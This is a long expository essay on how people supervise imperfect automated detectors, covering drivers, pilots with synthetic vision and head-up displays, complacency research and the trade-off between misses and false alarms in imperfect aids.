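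A second model recovered the missing findings. It received the original description of the scan and the first model's report, with instructions to flag any critical finding the report had left out. In 24 cases where the first model had mentioned no critical findings, the second caught all of them, and it raised three false alerts in 24 cases with nothing to flag. It could do this because the description it read contained the findings. A second model looking at the same dark picture as the first would not have that information.

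### When the driver and the detector miss the same thing

An engineer estimating how often a hazard will get past both the detector and the person supervising it might multiply their miss rates. In the 1999 student experiment, the aid was silent on 6 of 100 events, and students without the aid missed 3% of those six. If students with the aid had checked just as well, the share of events missed by both would have been:

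0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0018, or 0.18%

That is one event in 556. But according to Skitka, the students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six silent events on average. That is 2.44 out of 100 events, or one in 41, more than 13 times the estimate. The estimate is too low because it multiplies by the miss rate of people working alone instead of the miss rate of people whose aid has just stayed silent, which was 41%.

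The figure of 13 is rough, because the 40 or so students who flew without the aid made only about seven misses in total. Because of chance, the true ratio could be half or twice as large, but it would still be far above one.

All of this dependence came from the aid's effect on the students. On a road there is another source, because some hazards are hard for cameras and eyes alike. Suppose that 80% of hazards appear in good light, where the detector misses 2% and an attentive driver 1%, and that 20% appear in bad light, where the detector misses 17% and the driver 11%. On average the detector misses 5% and the driver 3%, so multiplying the averages predicts that both will miss 0.15%. The true figure is 0.39%, or 2.6 times as many, although the detector has had no influence on the driver at all. In general:

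P(both miss) = (detector's average miss rate × driver's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the detector's and the driver's miss rates rise and fall together across situations, and it can be negative. For example, a detector may miss a white truck crossing the road in daylight that is obvious to anyone looking through the windscreen. If most of the detector's misses were like that, an attentive driver would catch more of them than the average miss rates predict. The best detector for an attentive driver to supervise is therefore one whose misses are easy for a person to see. A driver who has stopped watching loses this advantage, and his chance of catching a hazard falls most for the hazards he would have spotted most easily.

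The experiment's percentages can illustrate how much this might matter, though nobody has measured them for drivers. Suppose that a driver without a detector misses 3% of hazards, and that a driver with one responds to every alert but misses 41% of the hazards it does not report. Out of 1,000 hazards, the driver without a detector misses 30. A detector with 95% sensitivity leaves 50 unreported, and the driver misses about 20 of those, which is fewer than without the detector. If a tenth of the hazards are unfamiliar, the detector leaves 125 unreported and the driver misses about 51, which is more than without the detector. About 33 of those 51 are unfamiliar hazards, while a driver without a detector would miss three of the 100 unfamiliar hazards.

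With these figures, the detector has to catch about 93% of hazards (1 − 0.03/0.41) before it does more good than harm. This threshold depends heavily on how well the driver keeps watching. If the driver missed only 10% of the hazards the detector failed to report, any detector with a sensitivity above 70% would be an improvement.

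## Why does a computer-drawn scene look complete?

A driver who misses a stopped car that his display left out may have believed that the display showed everything on the road. Or he may not have considered the question, because he was absorbed in the picture and never compared it with the view through the windscreen. A line in the owner's manual might correct the false belief, but it may not help the absorbed driver, who may already know that the display is incomplete. The students in the 1999 flight experiment knew that their aid missed events, and they still overlooked many of the events it missed.

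Psychologists have proposed explanations of both kinds, and they developed several of them in tasks that have nothing to do with cockpits or cars.

### Why people overlook what is absent

Animals learn more easily from the presence of something than from its absence. In experiments published in 1969 and 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury showed pigeons two displays that were identical except for one small mark, and gave them food for pecking at only one. The pigeons readily learned the difference when the mark was on the rewarded display. When the mark was on the other display, so that its absence signalled food, they tended to keep pecking at both. Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) found the same asymmetry, called the feature-positive effect, in adults who had to work out which patterns of symbols an experimenter counted as correct.

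When a car's display misses a hazard, the sign of the error is a missing symbol, which should be harder to learn from than a symbol that appears. The pigeons also found out on every trial whether they would be fed, while a driver may never learn that his display left something out. The feature-positive effect may explain why a driver doesn't notice that a car is missing from the screen, but it cannot explain why he fails to see that car on the road.

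People also overlook what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked them to divide the failures among its branches. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism. It also had a branch for all other problems, which received 7.8% of failures on average. Another group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and vandalism branches. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to:

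19.5% + 14.4% + 5.1% + 7.8% = 46.8%

The second group gave "all other problems" 14.0%. Only about a sixth of the share that belonged to the missing branches went to this category, and the rest went to the visible branches. Mechanics also underestimated what was missing, so knowing about cars did not fully prevent the error.

Hirt and Castellan (1988) objected that when a branch is missing from a fault tree, people may put its causes under a neighbouring branch. Someone who sees no ignition branch could reasonably count a weak spark as a battery problem, so some of the apparent neglect may only reflect how people sort causes. The objection is weaker for a car's display, because nobody would count a stopped truck as part of the symbol for a different vehicle. The fault tree also had a branch that reminded readers of other causes, which a display of detected vehicles usually lacks.

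Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues found that people neglect missing information in a similar way when they judge products. People who read a short description often formed a strong opinion from the few features it listed. They were more cautious when something drew their attention to what was missing, or when they knew enough about the product to expect certain details. A driver would similarly need to know, for example, that his detector has no category for crossing trucks, and the manual may not tell him.

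None of these experiments involved supervising a machine. They make it plausible that a driver would not think about what is missing from a display. But a driver can also look out of the window, while the people sorting car faults had only the diagram and their own knowledge.

### Faith in realistic pictures

A drawn scene may be more persuasive than a list because it resembles the view from a window. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) use the title phrase to mean misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. In studies for the US Navy, they repeatedly found that people preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse.

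Smallman and St. John trace this faith to everyday vision. The eyes sample only a little of a scene, and the brain fills in the rest using assumptions that are usually good enough. But because the world appears at once, without effort and apparently in full, people imagine that their eyes copy the scene onto a screen in the mind. In a 1998 demonstration by Simons and Levin, an experimenter asked passers-by for directions. During each conversation, two men carrying a door walked between the two speakers, and a different person took the experimenter's place behind it. Most passers-by did not notice the change.

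One set of Navy tests compared small three-dimensional models of ships and aircraft with flat military symbols. People preferred the models but identified the symbols better. Many real aircraft look alike, so accurate models do too, while a designer can make symbols as different as necessary. In a three-dimensional view, people can also confuse an aircraft's heading with its descent, because both change the way the model points on the screen.

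Other tests measured whether people noticed changes on a busy display. Even while actively monitoring, they detected some changes at close to chance, and they overestimated how many they would catch. A table called CHEX, which automatically listed the important changes, improved response times by as much as 80% and reduced the miss rate to zero. People did worse with an instant replay than with no tool, because they missed new changes while replaying old ones, although many participants and other specialists had expected it to help.

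Smallman and St. John designed CHEX themselves, and it could list the changes because the computer already had them in its data. The studies therefore concern people who wrongly think they have taken in everything on the screen. A driver who relies on a blank patch also assumes that everything on the road is on the screen, and someone can make one mistake without the other. For example, a naval officer might overestimate how many changes he notices on a radar display and still know that submerged submarines do not appear on it.

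Naive realism might still encourage the second assumption. If looking at a picture feels like looking at the road, a blank patch may feel like road that the driver has checked. This extends the theory beyond the Navy experiments, which did not test how people respond to a hazard missing from the computer's data. Wanting realism can also be reasonable, since, as Smallman and St. John acknowledge, users may worry that a designer will leave out information they need.

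It is also unclear how realistic a typical car display is by Smallman and St. John's definition. Grey blocks on a plain background look nothing like traffic, which should limit how much people trust them. But Smallman and St. John also count a display as realistic if it updates in real time, and the blocks move as the traffic does. *Naïve Realism* (2011), a later paper on the theory, likewise reports that greater realism often impairs performance, so a plain drawing may well be better for showing the objects it includes.

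Smallman and St. John recommend simplifying a display by removing detail that the task does not require. If a designer leaves trees, kerbs and parked cars off a car's screen, a driver who sees something outside that is missing from the screen cannot easily tell whether the detector missed it or the designer left it out. He may reasonably assume that the designer considered it unimportant.

### When silence is good evidence

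Readers can sometimes correctly conclude that something is absent because a source does not mention it. A traveller who finds no three o'clock train in a current timetable can conclude that none is scheduled, because the timetable lists every scheduled train. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, a term from Reiter's 1978 work on databases. It means treating a statement as false if the database neither contains nor implies it, so an airline needs to record only the routes it flies.

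Textbooks traditionally call it a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, to infer that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued that the strength of such an argument depends on what one believed beforehand and how likely the evidence was to turn up if the claim were true. The formula for a hazard behind an empty display works the same way. In Oaksford and Hahn's experiments, people found it more convincing that a drug had no side effects when more tests had failed to find any. People can therefore take the quality of negative evidence into account, at least when an experimenter describes it to them.

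The source has to be complete for the particular question. Suppose a terrain database contains every mountain in a region but no aircraft. A pilot who sees no mountain in the picture can be confident that there isn't one ahead, provided the system has his position right. But the database has zero sensitivity to aircraft, so seeing none in the picture doesn't change the chance that one is ahead.

Soldiers face a similar problem with devices that identify friendly forces. The device sends a signal to a target, and a friendly target's transponder replies if it is working. If there is no reply, the device reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 100 targets are friendly and 90% of their transponders work. The device then reports "unknown" for 6 friends and 40 others, so 13% of the unknown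 targets are friends. If only 70% work, 18 of the 58 unknown targets, or 31%, are friends.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested 24 people in a simulated combat task with an aid of this kind. They varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their decisions to its reliability more appropriately than the others did, which suggests that information about an aid's silence can improve decisions. Participants who trusted the aid's feedback more also relied on it more, but believing that the aid was reliable did not by itself predict reliance.

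A driver who treats a blank patch on the display as clear road takes missing information as a sign of safety, unlike a soldier who treats every unknown target as an enemy. The soldier has the advantage of seeing the target and getting a message that identification failed. A car's display normally gives the driver no such message, and he has to notice the hazard before he can wonder why it isn't on the screen.

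### Pilots who met something the picture left out

The closest tests of a drawn scene with a missing obstacle come from aviation. Synthetic vision is a cockpit display that draws the terrain ahead from a stored database. Bailey, Kramer and Prinzel, in *Crew and Display Concepts Evaluation for Synthetic / Enhanced Vision Systems*, explain that NASA wanted it to give pilots the operational benefits of a clear day regardless of visibility. They contrast it with enhanced vision, which shows an image from a sensor. A sensor might detect a truck that has just driven onto a runway, but a picture drawn only from stored terrain will not show it.

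Thomas and Wickens (2004) studied pilots who flew with synthetic vision and encountered events outside the aircraft that the display did not show. Wickens and Alexander (2009) examined this and related work on how such displays hold pilots' attention. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that pilots in experiments by NASA and the University of Illinois missed events in or near their flight path often enough to cause concern. They missed more when a compelling three-dimensional cockpit display attracted their attention.

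Wickens and colleagues combined results from 25 studies that exposed pilots to unexpected events in realistic flight simulators. The events included an aircraft or a radio tower in the flight path, another aircraft or vehicle entering the runway, and warnings on the instrument panel. Across all conditions, pilots missed 32% of them.

The analysis compared flights with and without a "highway in the sky", a tunnel of frames on the display that the pilot flies through to stay on course. Pilots missed 55% of completely unexpected events outside the cockpit with the tunnel and 33% without it. If the two sets of flights were otherwise alike, the tunnel caused 40% of the misses on flights that used it (22 of every 55). The equivalent share in the 1999 student experiment was 93%, because students without the aid hardly missed anything. Pilots without the tunnel still missed a third of these events,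 so much of the problem would remain if airlines removed the tunnel.

Wickens and colleagues added up the events and misses from studies that used different pilots, simulators and obstacles. Some of the studies tested flights both with and without a tunnel, but others contributed flights of only one kind. The gap of 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences between the studies other than the tunnel could have contributed to it.

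The comparison also concerns the tunnel rather than the terrain picture, because both groups in the experiment by Iani and Wickens (2004), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, had a terrain picture. To find out whether the drawn terrain itself makes pilots miss obstacles, researchers would have to add or remove it while keeping the guidance the same. The 55% figure is therefore good evidence that a compelling cockpit display can go with missed obstacles, but weak evidence that pilots miss them because they think the terrain picture is complete.

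### Missing something in plain view

A display can hold a pilot's attention even if it does not depict the surroundings. A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, so the pilot sees the information and the runway in the same direction. Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, tested one with eight airline pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator. Each flew 18 approaches with the display and 13 with conventional instruments, in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear. On some approaches, an unexpected obstacle was on the runway.

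The pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond to the obstacle with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an airliner would travel about 170 metres in the extra time. Two of the eight pilots never saw the obstacle when using the display. With so few pilots, the true proportion who would miss it could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%, and Wickens and colleagues note that the original study reported no statistical tests on detection. The pilots flew more accurately with the display, both vertically and laterally.

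These misses are hard to attribute to a belief that the display was complete, because it gave the pilots guidance for flying the approach and was not presented as showing what was on the runway. The pilots also didn't have to look down to use it. Psychologists call the effect attentional tunnelling, concentrating on one source of information and neglecting others. *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology* (Foyle, Dowell and Hooey, 2001) discusses earlier work in which this occurred when the flight symbols were close to the relevant part of the outside scene. Putting information near the road therefore does not guarantee that people will take in both.

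The results that Wickens and colleagues combined are less consistent for head-up displays than for tunnels. The table shows the percentage of events that pilots missed.

| Display and type of event | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, first surprise, outside the cockpit | 55% | 33% |
| Head-up display, all events outside the cockpit | 36% | 27% |
| Head-up display, first surprise, any location | 37% | 48% |
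| Head-up display, later events, any location | 40% | 28% |

Pilots with a head-up display missed more of the outside events and more of the later events than pilots without one. They appeared to miss fewer first surprises, but this difference was not statistically significant. Some of the flights without a head-up display had a tunnel, which probably raised their miss rate, so the analysis does not show how a head-up display affects a pilot's detection of a first surprise.

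Attention can narrow, or tunnel, without any special display. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) lists managing a fault among the causes of tunnelling, along with compelling three-dimensional displays and complacency from automation. Iani and Wickens give the example of an airliner that crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1972 after its crew became so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear indicator that they did not notice the aircraft slowly descending. The crash killed 99 people.

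Calling a display compelling risks circular reasoning. If the word only means that people find it hard to look away, it cannot explain why they fail to look away. *Task Management in Aviation* (2007) suggests reducing this problem by identifying compelling features in advance, independently of how people behave. The flight tunnel is a candidate because researchers can specify it before the experiment and then test whether it draws attention from other tasks.

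In a study by Iani and Wickens, 40 pilots each flew three five-minute approaches over a computer-drawn section of Yosemite National Park. Half the pilots followed a tunnel drawn in the scene, and the other half followed written commands elsewhere on the screen. On the last approach, a storm on the cockpit map unexpectedly changed direction. Afterwards, 12 of the 20 pilots with a tunnel said they had noticed the change, compared with 4 of the 20 without one. Iani and Wickens had expected the tunnel to make pilots less likely to notice.

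The tunnel probably left pilots with more attention to spare. Pilots who had it strayed an average of 15 metres from the intended path, while the others strayed 203 metres and had to gather guidance from several parts of the display. But the storm was on the cockpit display. A tunnel could help pilots notice a change there and still make them less likely to see a radio tower through the windscreen, so this result does not contradict the 55% miss rate. It does show that a compelling display does not always draw attention away from everything else.

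Asking the pilots afterward also makes the exact numbers uncertain, because a pilot could notice a storm and forget it, or claim to have noticed one that he hadn't. Half of the pilots in each group also received a radio call from air traffic control about the storm. Among these, 8 of 10 with a tunnel and 4 of 10 without one reported noticing the change. Among the pilots who had only the map, 4 with a tunnel and none without one reported noticing it.

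### Cues that draw attention away from other objects

The cues used in cueing experiments more closely resemble the bounding boxes on a car's display. Yeh and Wickens (2001) had people search simulated terrain for military targets while a display marked some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected, unmarked ones. Researchers have since tested whether overlays in cars and computer marks on medical images also draw attention away from what they leave unmarked.

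A cue can make people miss an unmarked target even if they don't believe that the unmarked area is empty. Examining the marked target takes time that they could have spent searching elsewhere. They may also stop searching after dealing with it, because finding one object makes the job feel finished. If the cue only takes up time, people should find the unmarked target when they have long enough to look, but those who have decided that the search is over will still miss it.

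### Separating belief from attention

Wickens and colleagues also used a computer model called N-SEEV (noticing, salience, expectancy, effort and value) to test whether pilots' eye movements could explain the misses. A simulated eye looks at a new place twice a second. It is more likely to look at places that stand out, change often or matter to the task, and less likely to look at those that take effort to reach. When an unexpected event appears, the model counts it as missed if the eye does not reach it within 7.5 seconds.

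For flights with a tunnel, the researchers set the model's expectancy and value for the main flight instrument as high as possible. For flights without one, they lowered both settings and raised the value of looking outside from 0.3 to 0.5. They ran the model 1,000 times for each condition. It reproduced the difference between the two conditions almost exactly, although it did not explicitly represent any belief about what the display left out.

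This shows that attention could account for the tunnel's effect, but it doesn't rule out belief as a cause. A pilot who thinks the display shows every obstacle has less reason to look outside, and a modeller could represent that belief by lowering the value of the outside view. The researchers' settings describe where a pilot looks but not why. Their evidence for the model as a whole is also limited. They compared six predicted miss rates with six observed ones and found a correlation of 0.73, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. They also chose the 7.5-second limit partly because it fitted the observed miss rates best.

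Pilots' responses to later events may be a sign of belief or expectation. They missed 50% of the first surprises outside the cockpit but only 23% of later ones. The first surprise may have taught them that the window could show something important that the instruments did not, or it may just have made them more alert. Some of the gap is probably due to the fact that more of the studies of first surprises used a tunnel. Inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% of first surprises and 41% of later events.

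An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two groups of pilots the same synthetic vision display, tunnel and flying task. Researchers would tell one group that the database contains no radio towers built in the past year, and tell the other nothing about its contents. They would then put a new tower in the flight path and track where the pilots looked. If the first group looked outside more and missed fewer towers, beliefs about the picture would matter. If both groups missed towers equally often, even though the first group correctly recalled afterwards what the database lacked, attention would be the better explanation. The warning might make pilots more alert in general, so a third group would need an equally serious warning about something unrelated to the database.

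## Do people check less as the detector gets better?

People check the evidence behind a detector less often when they have reason to think it never fails. But in the experiment that first measured this kind of complacency, how well people supervised the detector depended on whether its failure rate stayed the same, and how often it failed made no measurable difference.

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored its systems.

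### Steady and changing reliability

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design in detail. The 24 participants used a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre of one window, and pumped fuel between tanks in another to keep the two main ones at the right level. A third window showed four gauges with constantly moving pointers. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one pointer shifted away from the centre. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key before the fault went away by itself.

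In this experiment, reliability means the share of faults that the automation caught (its sensitivity). For half of the participants, it stayed constant. The automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%) for six of them, and only nine (56.25%) for the other six. For everyone else, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. In both groups, the automation missed an average of 45 faults per participant in the first 100 minutes. In the last 20 minutes, it stopped working altogether. The researchers had told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but had also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

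During the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the automation missed. After the fourth block it caught over 80% of them, while the rate for the group with constant reliability stayed low. When the automation stopped, the constant group improved but never matched the other group. Both groups had detected faults well when they practised without automation, so the constant group had not been worse at the task to begin with.

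Within the constant group, people whose automation caught 87.5% of faults did not differ significantly from those whose automation caught 56.25%. Parasuraman and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. The less reliable aid missed seven faults every ten minutes, which gave its users plenty of reasons to watch the gauges. But with six people on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. It could reliably have detected only a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of having an aid at all in Skitka's student experiment.

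The researchers had predicted the difference between constant and changing reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. Such a commitment is a mindset that forms when a person first encounters a device and strengthens with every similar encounter. Automation that behaves the same way in every block gives the person no reason to revise that mindset.

The design of the task suggests another explanation. As in Skitka's experiment, participants got no sign that they had missed a fault. Someone who noticed one in three of the better automation's failures would see 14 red lights and less than one failure in an average block, and could reasonably conclude that the automation caught about 95% of faults. It would seem more reliable the less he checked. This cannot be the full explanation, because Skitka's students underrated their aid.

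A driver's experience is usually closer to the constant condition, because he drives the same car on the same commute and nothing goes wrong. The detector's sensitivity does change, in darkness for example, but he can learn from the change only if he notices some of the misses.

### Detectors that rarely fail

Automation that misses one fault in eight would be unacceptable in a real cockpit. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still impair performance after a total failure at 99% to 100% reliability, but they did not test reliability that high. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew manually while monitoring automated systems. At the reliability levels of real systems, people's monitoring was severely impaired, and it got worse as they gained experience with the system.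 Muir and Moray also found that the more operators trusted automation, the less they monitored it.

People who check less do not necessarily miss more hazards. Suppose a detector's sensitivity improves from 90% to 99%, and its user, who used to miss 30% of the hazards it failed to report, stops checking and misses all of them. He is still safer than before, because the share of hazards missed by both him and the detector falls from 3% to 1%. The danger is in conditions where the new detector is no better than the old one. If its sensitivity drops to 90% in fog, he now misses 10% of hazards there instead of 3%.

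### Competition for attention

In one of the two 1993 experiments, participants had no task except monitoring the systems, and they caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or changing. If complacency were simply a high opinion of the automation, it should have appeared here too, because removing people's other tasks gives them no new reason to doubt the automation.

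Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains complacency through attention. People with several tasks give less attention to the one that automation is handling and more to those they have to do themselves. How much attention they shift depends on the system's reliability and consistency, their attitude to technology, and how busy they are. Most of the time nothing bad happens, which encourages them to check even less, but if they notice a failure, they start checking again. On this account, automation bias and complacency overlap, and attention is central to both. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

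A companion experiment in the 1992 report supports the idea of competition. When automation took over the joystick or fuel task, people responded faster to faults on the gauges, and perhaps more accurately, although the benefit faded with practice. Parasuraman and colleagues also planted small irregularities in whichever task was automated and asked people afterwards which they had noticed. People reported 50% of those in the joystick task, 40% of those on the gauges and 25% of those in the fuel system. They may have seen and forgotten some of the rest.

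The main experiment fits the account less well. If the constant group had moved its attention from the gauges to the joystick and the fuel, it should have done better at those two tasks, but it did not. The other group caught more faults without doing measurably worse at the other tasks. Perhaps the constant group's extra attention went into tasks it was already doing as well as it could, or perhaps some of that attention did not help with any task.

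Learning could also produce the pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates a person as a network of simple linked units, in which experience strengthens or weakens the links. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effect of changing reliability, and the effect of handing control back to the person from time to time. The model doesn't include an opinion of the automation or a sense of satisfaction, so a habit of not responding might be enough to explain much of what people do.

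### Not looking, and looking without taking in

The number of faults someone misses doesn't show whether they never looked at the gauge or looked at it without taking it in.

Eye-tracking can identify people who did not look. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eye movements of air traffic controllers using an aid that flagged aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid, and their misses were associated with fewer looks at the radar display.

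Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997) drew the automated task on top of the manual one, so that people had the gauges in view while they steered. Complacency still occurred. A person following a small target may not look directly at a pointer beside it, so this result does not prove that anyone looked directly at a fault and missed it. But it agrees with the head-up display results, in which some pilots missed an obstacle on the runway even though they had the runway in view behind the symbols.

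Manzey and his colleagues have studied the problem using a simulated life-support system and an aid that diagnoses its faults. Participants can call up readings to verify a diagnosis, and the software records which ones they choose. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) concluded that people follow a wrong diagnosis for three reasons. Some do not call up all the readings that would expose it, some see the contradictory readings but discount them, and some call up the right readings but process them too inattentively to notice the contradiction.

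These were errors of commission, but each has a counterpart when the detector gives no warning. A driver may fail to look at the road. He may see a dark shape ahead and dismiss it as a shadow because the car has not reacted, or he may look at the shape while thinking about something else. A camera that follows his gaze can detect only the failure to look.

### Is complacency a fault?

In the 1970s, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had a category for complacency in its incident reports. Its coding manual, as Parasuraman and colleagues quote it, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Applying that definition requires knowing which assumption would have been justified.

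Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue that a missed event does not show whether an operator checked too little. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, they write that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They reason that someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once. In the 1992 experiment, a fault that the automation missed lasted ten seconds. A participant who looked at the gauges exactly every 20 seconds would miss half of these faults, however carefully he looked. If his other tasks made 20 seconds the best interval, those misses would not mean he had checked too little.

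A simple model shows how far this argument can go. Let r be the number of faults per second that the automation misses, D the number of seconds each one lasts, and T the interval between looks. Let c be the cost of a look, in worse performance on other tasks, and L the cost of missing a fault. If T is at least as long as D, the person catches a share D/T of the faults, and his total cost per second is:

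c/T + rL(1 − D/T) = rL + (c − rLD)/T

When c is smaller than rLD, the total falls as the interval gets shorter, so he should look every D seconds and catch everything. When c is larger, the total falls as the interval gets longer, so he should never look.

The automation that caught 87.5% of faults missed two every 600 seconds, and each lasted ten seconds, so looking was worthwhile if missing a fault was more than 30 times as bad as having to look. For the automation that caught 56.25%, the threshold was about 9 times. If the automation had caught 99.9%, it would have been 3,750 times. A person who reasonably judged missing a fault to be only 1,000 times as bad should then never have looked, and would have missed every fault the automation missed without being complacent.

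In practice, the first few checks usually take very little time from other work, because almost everyone has a spare second now and then. An occasional check is therefore worthwhile even when the model's optimal rate is zero. Still, as a detector gets better, checking it less can be the right response, and someone who correctly checks less will miss a larger share of its rare failures. Moray later used the term "eutactic" for monitoring at the right rate, as distinct from complacency or excessive scepticism.

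Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object to the concept of complacency itself. They call it a folk model, an everyday label that sounds like an explanation but does not break the behaviour down into anything more specific. An investigator infers from a pilot's missing something that he was complacent, then uses that complacency to explain the miss. No evidence could count against such an explanation, and it fits almost any accident in which a person failed to notice a problem.

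One way to avoid circular reasoning is to measure checking separately from the errors it is supposed to explain, since the two could then turn out to be unrelated. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured complacency this way in 24 participants who used a diagnostic aid for a simulated process control system. They compared the readings each person called up with the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. People checked too few, and those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Participants who had seen the aid fail in training checked more.

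This answers Dekker and Hollnagel better than it answers Moray and Inagaki. Bahner and colleagues set the standard at complete verification, but Moray and Inagaki ask whether that is worth the effort when an aid is nearly always right. The standard is also harder to apply to a silent detector. A diagnosis can be checked against a definite list of readings, but a driver would have to watch the whole road to verify an empty display.

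*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses Moray and Inagaki's challenge more directly. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds the one with the lowest penalty. In this model, the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. When the model was applied to earlier data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty.

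In the simple model above, too, the best strategy can be the same whatever the reliability. If missing a fault is more than 30 times as bad as having to look, the best strategy is to look every ten seconds with either version of the automation. The verdict then depends on how bad the modeller assumes a missed fault is relative to a look. Participants in the 1992 experiment had to guess this, because they were told to concentrate on two tasks and also supervise the third, but not how many seconds of good steering a missed fault was worth.

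Even without knowing the exact tradeoffs, the constant group's low detection rate in that experiment is hard to defend as the best use of limited attention. The group with changing reliability had the same tasks and instructions, and the automation missed the same number of faults on average. That group caught more of the missed faults and did no worse at anything else, so the constant group could evidently have checked more with little or no loss. However, the experiment measured this loss only in the tasks it scored, and people may also have been saving themselves effort, which has some value to them.

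Moray and Inagaki's criticism therefore holds against anyone who infers complacency from a missed event alone, such as an investigator with no record of where the driver was looking. It is weaker against studies that measure checking or compare groups with the same workload. The Level 2 rule that drivers must watch constantly avoids the problem, but almost every driver breaks it at some point, including those who check as often as the detector's reliability warrants.

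### How misses and false alarms affect behaviour

Users can develop different habits with two equally accurate detectors if one is prone to misses and the other to false alarms. Meyer (2001) distinguished reliance (staying passive when the detector is silent) from compliance (acting when it alerts). In theory, misses should reduce reliance and false alarms should reduce compliance. Lowering the reporting threshold, which produces fewer misses but more false alarms, would then increase reliance and reduce compliance.

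Dixon and Wickens developed this idea in experiments with simulated drones, including the two in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006). They found that more misses made people worse at their other tasks, presumably because they were watching the drone's gauges, and that more false alarms made them slower to respond to real failures. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used an eye-tracker to see where people were looking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*.

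Thirty-nine student pilots flew a drone to a series of targets, searched a camera picture for small camouflaged objects on the way, and watched gauges for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no aid, and a second had an aid that sounded an alert at every failure. The other two groups had aids that were right only 60% of the time. One of these aids missed one failure and gave three false alarms, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which error it tended to make, but not how often.

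| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time looking at the camera picture | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| System failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Camouflaged objects found, when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

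The delay in the table starts at the alert, or at the failure itself for pilots with no aid. The viewing times come from quiet periods, when the pilots were mostly waiting to see whether anything would happen.

With a perfect aid, pilots looked at the gauges less than half as much as with no aid. This is the most direct evidence that people check less when a detector is better, and one of the study's statistically strongest results. It is not evidence of complacency, because the researchers had told these pilots that the aid was perfect. The pilots spent the time they saved looking at the camera picture but did not find more camouflaged objects there.

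Pilots whose aid missed failures went back to checking the gauges, as Meyer's theory predicts. They looked at the gauges even more than pilots without an aid did, apparently at the expense of the camera picture. When the aid did sound, they checked the gauges quickly, within about four seconds. But despite their extra watching in quiet periods, they detected only 58% of failures when they were busy, compared with 92% for pilots without an aid.

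The pilots whose aid gave false alarms did worst when busy. Their aid alerted them to nine of the ten failures in the experiment, but they took about as long to look at the gauges after an alert as unaided pilots took to find a failure. They then spent roughly another seven seconds making sure the failure was real. Most of their misses cannot have been errors of omission, because the aid had reported those failures and the pilots had stopped complying. Parasuraman and Riley call neglect of automation "disuse" and regard false alarms as a common cause.

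When pilots were not busy, all four groups detected every failure. This matches the 1993 finding that people supervise automation well when they have little else to do.

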